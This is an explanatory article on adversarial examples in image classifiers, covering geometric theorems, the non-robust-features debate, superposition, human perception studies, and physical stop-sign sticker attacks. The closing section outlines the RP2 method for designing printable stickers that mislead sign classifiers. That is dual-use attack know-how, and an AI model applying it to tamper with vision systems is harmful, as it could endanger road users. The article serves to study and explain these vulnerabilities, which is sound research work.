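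A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its score for a point on the inner sphere is an average of 500 numbers, weighted by the squares of the point's coordinates (after a rotation). The network makes no errors if all 500 numbers lie between 0.59 and 1. In one network trained on a million points, 325 of the 500 numbers were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about $10^{-20}$. A random point spreads its weight over all 500 numbers, so those that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. An attacker moves the point along the sphere to shift weight onto a few numbers that are too high, until they dominate the average.

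The researchers also proved that any classifier that makes mistakes on the inner sphere must have them close to most points. If it gets a share μ of the sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most approximately

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. For an error rate of one in ten million, it is about 0.23. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 thus only roughly doubles the best possible distance.

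Almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction one calls north. Errors are farthest from the other points when they are gathered in a cap around one pole. But on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches down to only 0.10 above the equator, so most points are close to its edge. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional spaces for nearly all points to be close to any set that isn't too small. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the spheres, and the networks' errors were about as far from other points as this geometry allows.

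### Are nearby errors unavoidable?

The spheres theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, and a classifier can solve the spheres problem without making any. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the simpler network on an unlimited supply of points, all 500 numbers ended up in the right range, and the adversarial examples disappeared. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution, which links any two points closer than a certain threshold. Random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a threshold slightly above 1.41 links the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. A small change to a test point doesn't affect this pattern.

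The theorem also doesn't carry over to real images in any simple way. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an imaginary error region that contained 1% of the digits but was an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier of about the same accuracy to have errors five times as far away. Something else must explain the rest of the brittleness, perhaps the way networks learn or the patterns they rely on.

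Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that covers even perfect classifiers. Take a picture at random from a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible pictures. The picture is either misclassified already or has a differently labelled picture within a Euclidean distance ε, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

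Here $U$ is the highest probability density of the class, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible pictures. The exponent includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. With $U = 1$ and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. In a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture, changing every value by 0.0026, less than one brightness level, gives a perturbation of length 1.

A class with $U = 1$ would consist almost entirely of static, whereas real photographs occupy a minute part of the space of possible pictures, which makes $U$ enormous. The theorem also counts every change of label as a failure, even if a person would agree that the new picture belongs to a different class. Its result is weak when the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, as it is in most attacks. Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi proved a related result in 2018 for pictures that a smooth function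 generates from random numbers. Whether that result applies to photographs also depends on how well such a function describes them.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how badly images violate the assumption that classes are spread out. They used pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated images sorted by the program that made them. For each class, they computed the volume of a box just large enough to hold all its pictures, with sides aligned to the directions in which the pictures varied most. The calculation needed more pictures than they had, so they added flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies. For seed pictures of 96 by 96 pixels, the average class volume was about $e^{-2.9n}$, where $n$ = 27,648 is the number of values in a picture.

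A class in such a small box has a $U$ of at least about $e^{80{,}000}$. The theorem's formula then gives a useful answer only if ε is about 160 or more, and the distance from a completely black picture to a completely white one is 166. For perturbations of any realistic size, the formula gives a meaningless negative number.

This removes the proof that nearby errors are inevitable, but doesn't show that a robust classifier exists. A robust classifier also requires the classes to be far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues think is generally impossible to check for real images. In their experiments, larger images were still easier to attack. They adversarially trained an EfficientNet network to recognize seeds and measured how much an attacker had to change the pixel values (as a root mean square) to fool it on 90% of the pictures. The attacker needed a change of 6.6 brightness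 levels when images were 64 pixels on a side, but only 1.2 when they were 400 pixels on a side.

The number of pixels can't be the full explanation. Enlarging a digit by copying each pixel into a block adds thousands of dimensions but no information. Shafahi and colleagues describe an image class for which robustness has no fundamental link to dimension, and conclude that the distribution of the data is the primary cause. The networks' design may also contribute, since *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the geometric arguments to untrained convolutional networks with random weights.

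### How many pictures does a network confidently call a cat?

Another approach is to look at the space that a network's classes take up, instead of the space that photographs take up. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied what they call a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, which is the set of all pictures that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The manifold for "cat" contains many photographs of cats, but it can also contain pictures that no person would call a cat.

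To draw samples from the set, they started with random static, in which each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They then changed the picture step by step in the direction that most increased the log-probability of "cat", keeping the values in the legal range, until the confidence exceeded 90%. They repeated this about a million times per class for CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 values, and estimated the effective dimension of the samples as

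$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}$$

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their $D$ principal directions. This quantity, the participation ratio, is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and $D$ if they vary equally in all of them.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard network that labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. It was about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network's set and about 20 for the photographs. The figure of 500 is a lower limit because this method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is extremely large.

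The gap was even larger for bigger pictures. On ImageNet, where the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 80%, a standard network had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. They also tested CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well a picture matches a written description. CLIP's scores aren't confidences, so the researchers instead required a similarity of 0.6, about twice what real photographs typically get for descriptions such as "an image of a cat". The participation ratio was over 135,000, again against about 20 for photographs. It was just as high when the description was a string of random letters.

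Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because the set of images that a classifier confidently labels "cat" extends in almost every direction, so any picture, including a photograph of a dog, is close to it. In a toy model with ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension increased from very low to the maximum. The average squared distance between two random points is 512, so a low-dimensional ellipsoid is hardly closer than another random point.

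The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional sets and that these sets are further from random pictures. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70% for changes of up to eight brightness levels. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of around 250, far above the 10 for photographs. Samples from most networks looked like static to a person, but for a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples in the lowest-dimensional classes were recognizable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

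The correlation is striking, but it doesn't establish that high dimension causes brittleness. The study didn't train any network to have a low-dimensional set, so it didn't test whether reducing the dimension directly makes a network more robust. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy through separate mechanisms. Confidence could also affect both. The robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they label correctly, so a 90% threshold selects a much more extreme set of pictures for them than for a standard network.

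Starting the search from static creates another problem, because a million pictures of pure static would already have a participation ratio of about 3,060. If the nearest confident "cat" is only a short distance from each starting picture, the samples will still be mostly static, which is enough to make them vary in nearly every direction. The high dimension and the short distance may therefore be two measurements of the same fact. The set's strict mathematical dimension is 3,072 even for a robust network, because any picture in it can change slightly in every direction and still get a confidence above 90%. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the search begins.

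Salvatore and colleagues checked whether their distances depended on the starting point. For the "truck" class, searches that started from photographs of other things travelled slightly less far than those that started from static, and the two distances were strongly correlated across networks. They didn't report a participation ratio for samples that began as photographs. The search also continues past the nearest error until it reaches one chosen class with high confidence, so the distances don't measure how far away the nearest error is. For the lowest-dimensional sets, the squared distance was about 600. Changing every value by eight brightness levels gives a squared distance of only about 3, yet attacks within that limit still succeed on some images even for the most robust networks.

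The experiments show that a standard network can confidently label an enormous variety of meaningless pictures, often after a small change to the picture. The idea that ordinary photographs are vulnerable because there are so many such pictures remains a hypothesis.

### The boundary around a photograph

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label of each. They then searched for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also located the decision boundary along 100 random mixtures of these directions to find out what happened between them.

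The boundary was only slightly further away in the later directions than in the first. The distance increased smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few directions, and the boundary usually stayed close between these directions too. For the normally trained network, the perturbations didn't become noticeable until after the 50th direction. Adversarial examples therefore fill a broad region around a typical photograph, which an attacker can reach by changing the image in many different directions. This is strong evidence against the early suggestion that they are isolated points.

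A single flat boundary couldn't produce this result. Once the search had used the direction perpendicular to it, all remaining directions would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. With ten classes and only flat boundaries, the search could find at most nine directions that reach a nearby boundary, one for each wrong label, so some of the boundaries must bend. Paiton and colleagues measured this curvature and found it considerably larger in the directions their search had chosen than in random ones. That fits with the nearly flat slices from 2016, each of which included a random direction.

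Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter. The training method affected both properties much more than the network's design or its accuracy on unaltered images did. The flatter boundary can be consistent with the idea that excessive linearity makes networks vulnerable, because under the distance formula a flat boundary can be near or far, depending on how steeply the logits change on the way to it.

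The 50 directions are a small fraction of the 3,072 that exist, and the greedy search gives only upper limits on the distances. Some of the random mixtures left the legal range of pixel values before they reached a boundary, so the researchers excluded them. Within the region they could measure, adversarial training also changed which wrong labels were nearby. For eight of the ten classes, the labels around an image became more varied and corresponded less closely to how the classes look to a person.

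## Are these mistakes faults, or answers to patterns people cannot see?

The distance to a decision boundary doesn't explain why a particular faint change should count as evidence for "gibbon". Perhaps it shouldn't, and the attacker has found a flaw in the network, such as overfitting to its training pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs instead contain faint patterns that do predict the label. In their explanation, networks learn these patterns because they raise accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with a change too small for a person to notice.

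### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The usefulness of a feature $f$ is its average agreement with the label, and an attacker can lower that agreement:

$$\text{usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big], \qquad \text{usefulness under attack} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

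A robust feature keeps a positive value under attack. A useful non-robust feature has a clearly positive value on ordinary pictures, but an attack can make that value negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

A made-up example shows why a good classifier would rely on such a feature. Suppose a classifier has two independent, normally distributed measurements of each picture. The first averages 1 for pandas and −1 for gibbons, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages only 0.02 for pandas and −0.02 for gibbons, but its standard deviation within each class is 0.01. The second measurement is fainter but more accurate: its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first. After scaling, the usefulness of the first is 0.71 and that of the second is 0.89. If an attacker can change each measurement by 0.04, these figures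 fall to 0.68 and −0.89.

The most accurate classifier for this problem gives the second measurement 200 times the weight of the first. Its log-odds for "panda" are $2(x_1 + 200x_2)$. For a typical panda this is 10, a confidence of 99.995%. After the attack the log-odds are about −6.1, and the classifier labels the picture "gibbon" with 99.8% confidence. Yet it makes as few mistakes as possible on ordinary pictures, and its confidence on them is perfectly calibrated. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this problem and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the scale on which the data naturally vary.

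### Training a network on wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that all seem mislabelled. They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad animal classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

The researchers first trained a ResNet-50, a common type of convolutional network. For each training picture, they picked a target class and used projected gradient descent to alter the picture until the network favoured that class. They limited the change to a Euclidean distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet, or about two brightness levels per pixel value in both cases. They then changed the picture's label to the target class, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might enter the new training set as a "cat". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested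 it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, target class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, target always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. In that training set, every picture that looks like a dog is labeled with the next class in the list. A person who learned the names from it would get nearly every test picture wrong, and random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The second network was right 43.7% of the time, and it could only have learned the correct names from the perturbations. So the perturbation toward "cat" must contain something that also occurs in real photographs of cats. If the perturbation had exploited only a quirk of the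 first network, the second network could have learned that quirk, but it wouldn't have helped with ordinary photographs.

A companion experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. For each CIFAR-10 picture, the researchers took an unrelated training picture and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it much as to the original. Ordinary training on these replacements gave a network 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, compared with 95.3% and 0% for ordinary training on the originals. When the researchers used a normally trained network to make the replacements, robust accuracy was again 0%. Changing only the training pictures can therefore make a network more robust, though adversarial training on the originals achieved a much higher robust accuracy of 70.9%.

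This account also offers an explanation for transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that networks trained on the same task make similar mistakes because they all resemble the same linear classifier. The newer explanation is that they learn the same fragile patterns from the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures from the last row of the table. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often when the designs were trained normally.

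### Objections and replies

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies by its authors. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation can also slightly strengthen robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but an attack that shifts the feature by 0.1 toward each new label creates a weak correlation that a new network could learn from. Goh calculated that this leakage accounts for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target experiment.

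Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had designed the fixed-target experiment for this reason. In that experiment, the robust features point firmly to the original class, and a small change to the image can't reverse them. That makes 43.7%, though lower, a better measure than 63.3% of what non-robust features can do.

Eric Wallace suggested that training on the relabelled pictures simply copies the first network's behaviour into the second. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the training can't be copying parameters. If it copies features, those features must be useful, or the second network would do badly on ordinary pictures. This makes Wallace's explanation close to their own.

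The most substantial challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. A standard attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted perturbations without such traces of the target class. He looked for changes that would make one network give the target label while ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, still gave the correct one. In symbols, he minimised

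$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $f$ the network under attack, $f_i$ the other networks, $t$ the target label and $y$ the correct one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with the next class in the list as the target.

| Attack and budget | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Test accuracy after training on the relabelled pictures |
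| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, maximum change of 8 levels | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum change of 8 levels | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard, Euclidean length of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean length of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

His perturbations fooled the original network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another, and a new network trained on the perturbed pictures learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Its accuracy was 2.5%, which is below chance, because it learned from the visible objects instead. It labelled 75.9% of test pictures as the next class, following the pattern in its training labels.

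Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns for a network to learn. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But Nakkiran also trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing the pixels by 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The vulnerability in this case is a flaw that comes from memorising wrong labels.

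Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had meant to claim only that repairing flaws like overfitting won't eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain, not that all adversarial examples come from such features or that the data alone are responsible. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations support their account of transfer, since new networks learned nothing from them and weren't fooled by them either. That seems right, although the claim they defended is more modest than their paper's title.

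They also said that networks trained on their fixed-target pictures learned the non-robust association better than the robust one. In Nakkiran's results, this seems to depend on the attack. With the standard attack and a Euclidean budget, his network predicted the correct class 33.2% of the time and the next class 27.3%. With a maximum-change budget, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible objects had more influence than the non-robust patterns.

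The formal definition is the weakest part of the theory. Nakkiran called it vacuous because, for every robust feature, one can define a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all real data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that a feature can also meet the definition by combining a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that if features were built this way, an attack would flip only the useless part, and networks trained on the relabelled pictures would fail on ordinary ones. The evidence for useful fragile patterns therefore comes from the experiment, not the definition.

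### Too many features for too few dimensions

A newer account attributes the weakness to how a network stores what it has learned. In this account, a feature is a property of the picture, such as fur or a wheel, that the network represents as a direction in the space of its internal values. Twenty internal values allow only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but the network can store more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because only a few features are present in any one picture.

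The overlap causes interference. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, then measuring feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum includes contributions from all the other features. Suppose 200 features each overlap with $j$ by 0.05. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 1 to the measurement of $j$ without adding any $j$ to the picture.

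*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 internal values and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features a network packed in. Networks with more of this packing, called superposition, were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, though vulnerability dipped around one arrangement in which features sit in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so the influence ran both ways.

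Gorton and Lewis studied real classifiers by comparing ResNet18 networks adversarially trained to different degrees on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a classifier's internal values from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. Attacking a network with projected gradient descent increased the average number of active features in its last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack increased it only to 128.

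This evidence is indirect, because nobody can change the superposition in a real classifier and see whether its robustness changes. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues seems to supply one. A network that has stopped using non-robust features has fewer features to represent, whether or not interference had made it vulnerable.

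*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task in which the correct class can be calculated after any perturbation. Each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each limit on perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between the network's internal features (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

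The same task suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. A stronger pattern of correlations, which forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement, raised it to 98%.

The effect was weaker in image classifiers with enough dimensions for their classes. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and checked how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other eight classes. With two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but the network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, one for each class, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay,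 a common technique that keeps parameters small, raised the correlation to 0.79 in networks without a narrow layer. The researchers concluded that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. Their main tests covered only the final layer, so they could have missed interference earlier in the network.

The two accounts can both be true. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because the perturbations contained interfering combinations of useful features. But the accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues consider a feature fragile if a small change to the picture can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. If they are right, some networks could become more robust by storing the same information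 with less overlap.

### Do the same changes affect people?

If adversarial perturbations contain real patterns, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring of the eye, then made perturbations of 32 brightness levels that fooled all ten. Participants saw a picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, then a series of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size and texture but almost eliminated its effect on networks.

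Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the adversarial pictures than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on them than on the control pictures. A later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The adversarial pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls (95% confidence interval).

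The perturbation may have caused some of those errors by hiding important details. So Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an airplane perturbed toward "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. People picked the targeted class significantly more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, which hidden details alone wouldn't explain. With no time limit, people were generally not fooled.

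Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness levels. They ran three experiments with almost 400 people in each. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed the two versions toward different wrong classes and asked about each class in turn. People might have to say, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Someone who chose the cleaner picture both times couldn't get both answers right.

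People chose the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In the omelette experiment, at two brightness levels, they chose it 52% of the time, against 85.3% for a network the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations. The effect on people is reliable, but tiny compared with the effect on a network.

Whether people can guess a network's answer is a separate and more disputed question. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can anticipate how a machine will label many kinds of adversarial image. Dujmović and colleagues disagreed in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, finding that agreement between people and networks depended on the choice of pictures and answer options, and fell to near chance when they controlled for these choices. Much of the agreement seemed to come from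 educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

Perturbations affect people much more when they are computed from a robust network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among the same nine animal classes that Ilyas and colleagues had used. When perturbations were limited to a Euclidean norm of 30, those from a normally trained network had little effect on people. With those from an adversarially trained network, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

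A budget of 30 is large for this field. Gaziv and colleagues note that attack studies typically use 3 or less, and that two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over the picture, changes each value by about 20 brightness levels. But random noise of that size doesn't stop people from recognising the animal, and mixing in part of a real photograph of the target class within the same budget had no measurable effect. People needed a perturbation about twice as large as the robust networks did for the same disruption. So adversarial training seems to bring a network's sensitivities closer to a person's, without making them the same.

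Later studies have used networks to predict finer details of perception. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated pictures on networks' decision boundaries to find ones that different people see differently. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) made subtle changes to pictures that shifted activity in macaques' visual cortex in directions a network had predicted.

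### What counts as a fault?

The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concluded from the relabelling experiment that the features behind adversarial examples are not just the result of overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people choose which changes to a picture shouldn't matter.

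Training rewards a network for predicting labels on pictures like those in its training set. A network that uses a faint but reliable pattern is doing this well, which is a good reason not to call every response to such a pattern a malfunction. But the people who use the classifier usually want to know which animal is in the picture. The faint pattern is a substitute for that information, and it works only as long as nobody tampers with it. If someone reverses the pattern and the panda is still plainly visible, "gibbon" is the wrong answer to the users' question, even though the pattern was real in the training data.

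The human standard works well for changes of one or two brightness levels, which hardly affect what people see, but less well for larger ones. At the largest budget that Gaziv and colleagues focused on, most people no longer gave the original label after a brief look, so it's unclear whether the change fooled them or turned the picture into one of something else. If a person with plenty of time would also choose the new label, a network that gives that label hasn't made a mistake, and the picture isn't an adversarial example.

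Whether an error comes from a flaw or a useful pattern matters mainly for how to fix it. A shorter training run fixed the errors on Nakkiran's black and white squares without reducing accuracy. Giving up a useful pattern, however, can make a classifier less accurate. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.3% to 90.8%.

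## Can stickers on a stop sign fool a car?

The attacks described so far change the numbers in an image file. An attacker normally can't edit the images inside a passing car, but can change the objects that its camera photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a phone. Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition systems with patterned eyeglass frames.

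*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known physical attack. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A classifier they had built themselves labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the video frames they checked. They cropped each frame to the sign before classifying it, and the classifier did not control the car.

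### Designing the stickers

A perturbation of one or two brightness levels is little use on a real sign, because a camera may not register it. The attacker can't control the background, and a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly. The sign also looks different as the distance and angle change, so a pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next.

Eykholt and colleagues' method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), therefore looks for a single pattern that works across many photographs. The researchers photographed road signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then made further versions by cropping the pictures, changing their brightness and distorting them. The method minimises

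$$\lambda\,\|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \text{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the photographs, $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants, and $J$ is the loss for that label, averaged over the photographs. The mask $M$ is a grid with a 1 wherever a sticker may go and a 0 everywhere else. $T_i$ fits the pattern to each photograph, so the pattern turns with the sign. The first term penalises large perturbations, and λ sets how heavily.

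The middle term is a non-printability score, based on one from the eyeglass study. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances from that colour to each colour a printer can produce. If the printer can produce the colour exactly, one distance is zero, so the product is zero and there is no penalty.

The researchers first searched with a mask covering the whole sign and measured the perturbation by the sum of its absolute changes. That measure favours a few concentrated changes, so the result showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then placed a mask shaped like graffiti or abstract art over those areas and searched again, this time measuring the perturbation by its Euclidean length.

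The stickers are easy to see. Eykholt and colleagues expected people to take them for ordinary vandalism and still recognise the stop sign, so the altered sign still counts as an adversarial example.

### What the two classifiers answered

The first classifier, LISA-CNN, is a small network with three convolutional layers. The researchers trained it on the 17 most common signs in a collection of American road signs, and it labelled 91% of the test images correctly. They trained the second, GTSRB-CNN, on a German collection in which they had replaced the German stop signs with American ones. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 95.7%. The researchers had full access to both networks, so their attacks were white-box.

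For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car and started filming about 250 feet from the sign. They drove towards it at no more than 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. An image counted as a success only if the classifier gave it the target label and correctly labelled a matching image of the clean sign.

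| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Target label | Stationary tests | Drive-by frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

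The famous figure of 100% for the art stickers thus comes from 15 photographs.

Some of these errors had low confidence. With the art stickers, LISA-CNN's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79% and averaged 62%. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, it gave 37% to "Speed Limit 45" and 31% to "Stop", so the attack barely succeeded there.

GTSRB-CNN was much more confident. In the 12 photographs that it labelled "Speed Limit 80", its confidence ranged from 55% to 99% and averaged 90%. But a modest shift in angle could change the label. At 15 feet, the network labelled the sign "Speed Limit 80" with 98% confidence from straight ahead, but "Stop" with 90% confidence from an angle of 15 degrees.

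Attacks on other objects gave equally mixed results. When the researchers altered only the arrow on a right-turn sign, LISA-CNN labelled the sign "Stop" in 11 of 15 photographs, but its confidence in that label never exceeded 52%. Inception v3 labelled a microwave oven with one sticker on it "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs, with 31% to 78% confidence. It also labelled a coffee mug with a sticker on it "cash machine" in 10 of 14 photographs, once with 99% confidence.

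### Finding the sign before labelling it

A car's camera films a whole street, so the software has to find a sign before labeling it. Unlike a classifier, a detector draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels each box.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the attackers' own pictures and videos. Both found every altered stop sign in the published pictures. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones, although both detectors did worse on small, distant signs.

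Lu and colleagues argued that an attack on a road-sign classifier is no particular threat by itself, because no application needs to label close-cropped pictures of signs. They also suspected that the cropping had made the attack easier. Cropping a picture to the edges of the sign and then resizing it makes a distant sign look much like a near one, and a slanted view look more like a frontal one. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the stickers would appear in a different part of the box each time.

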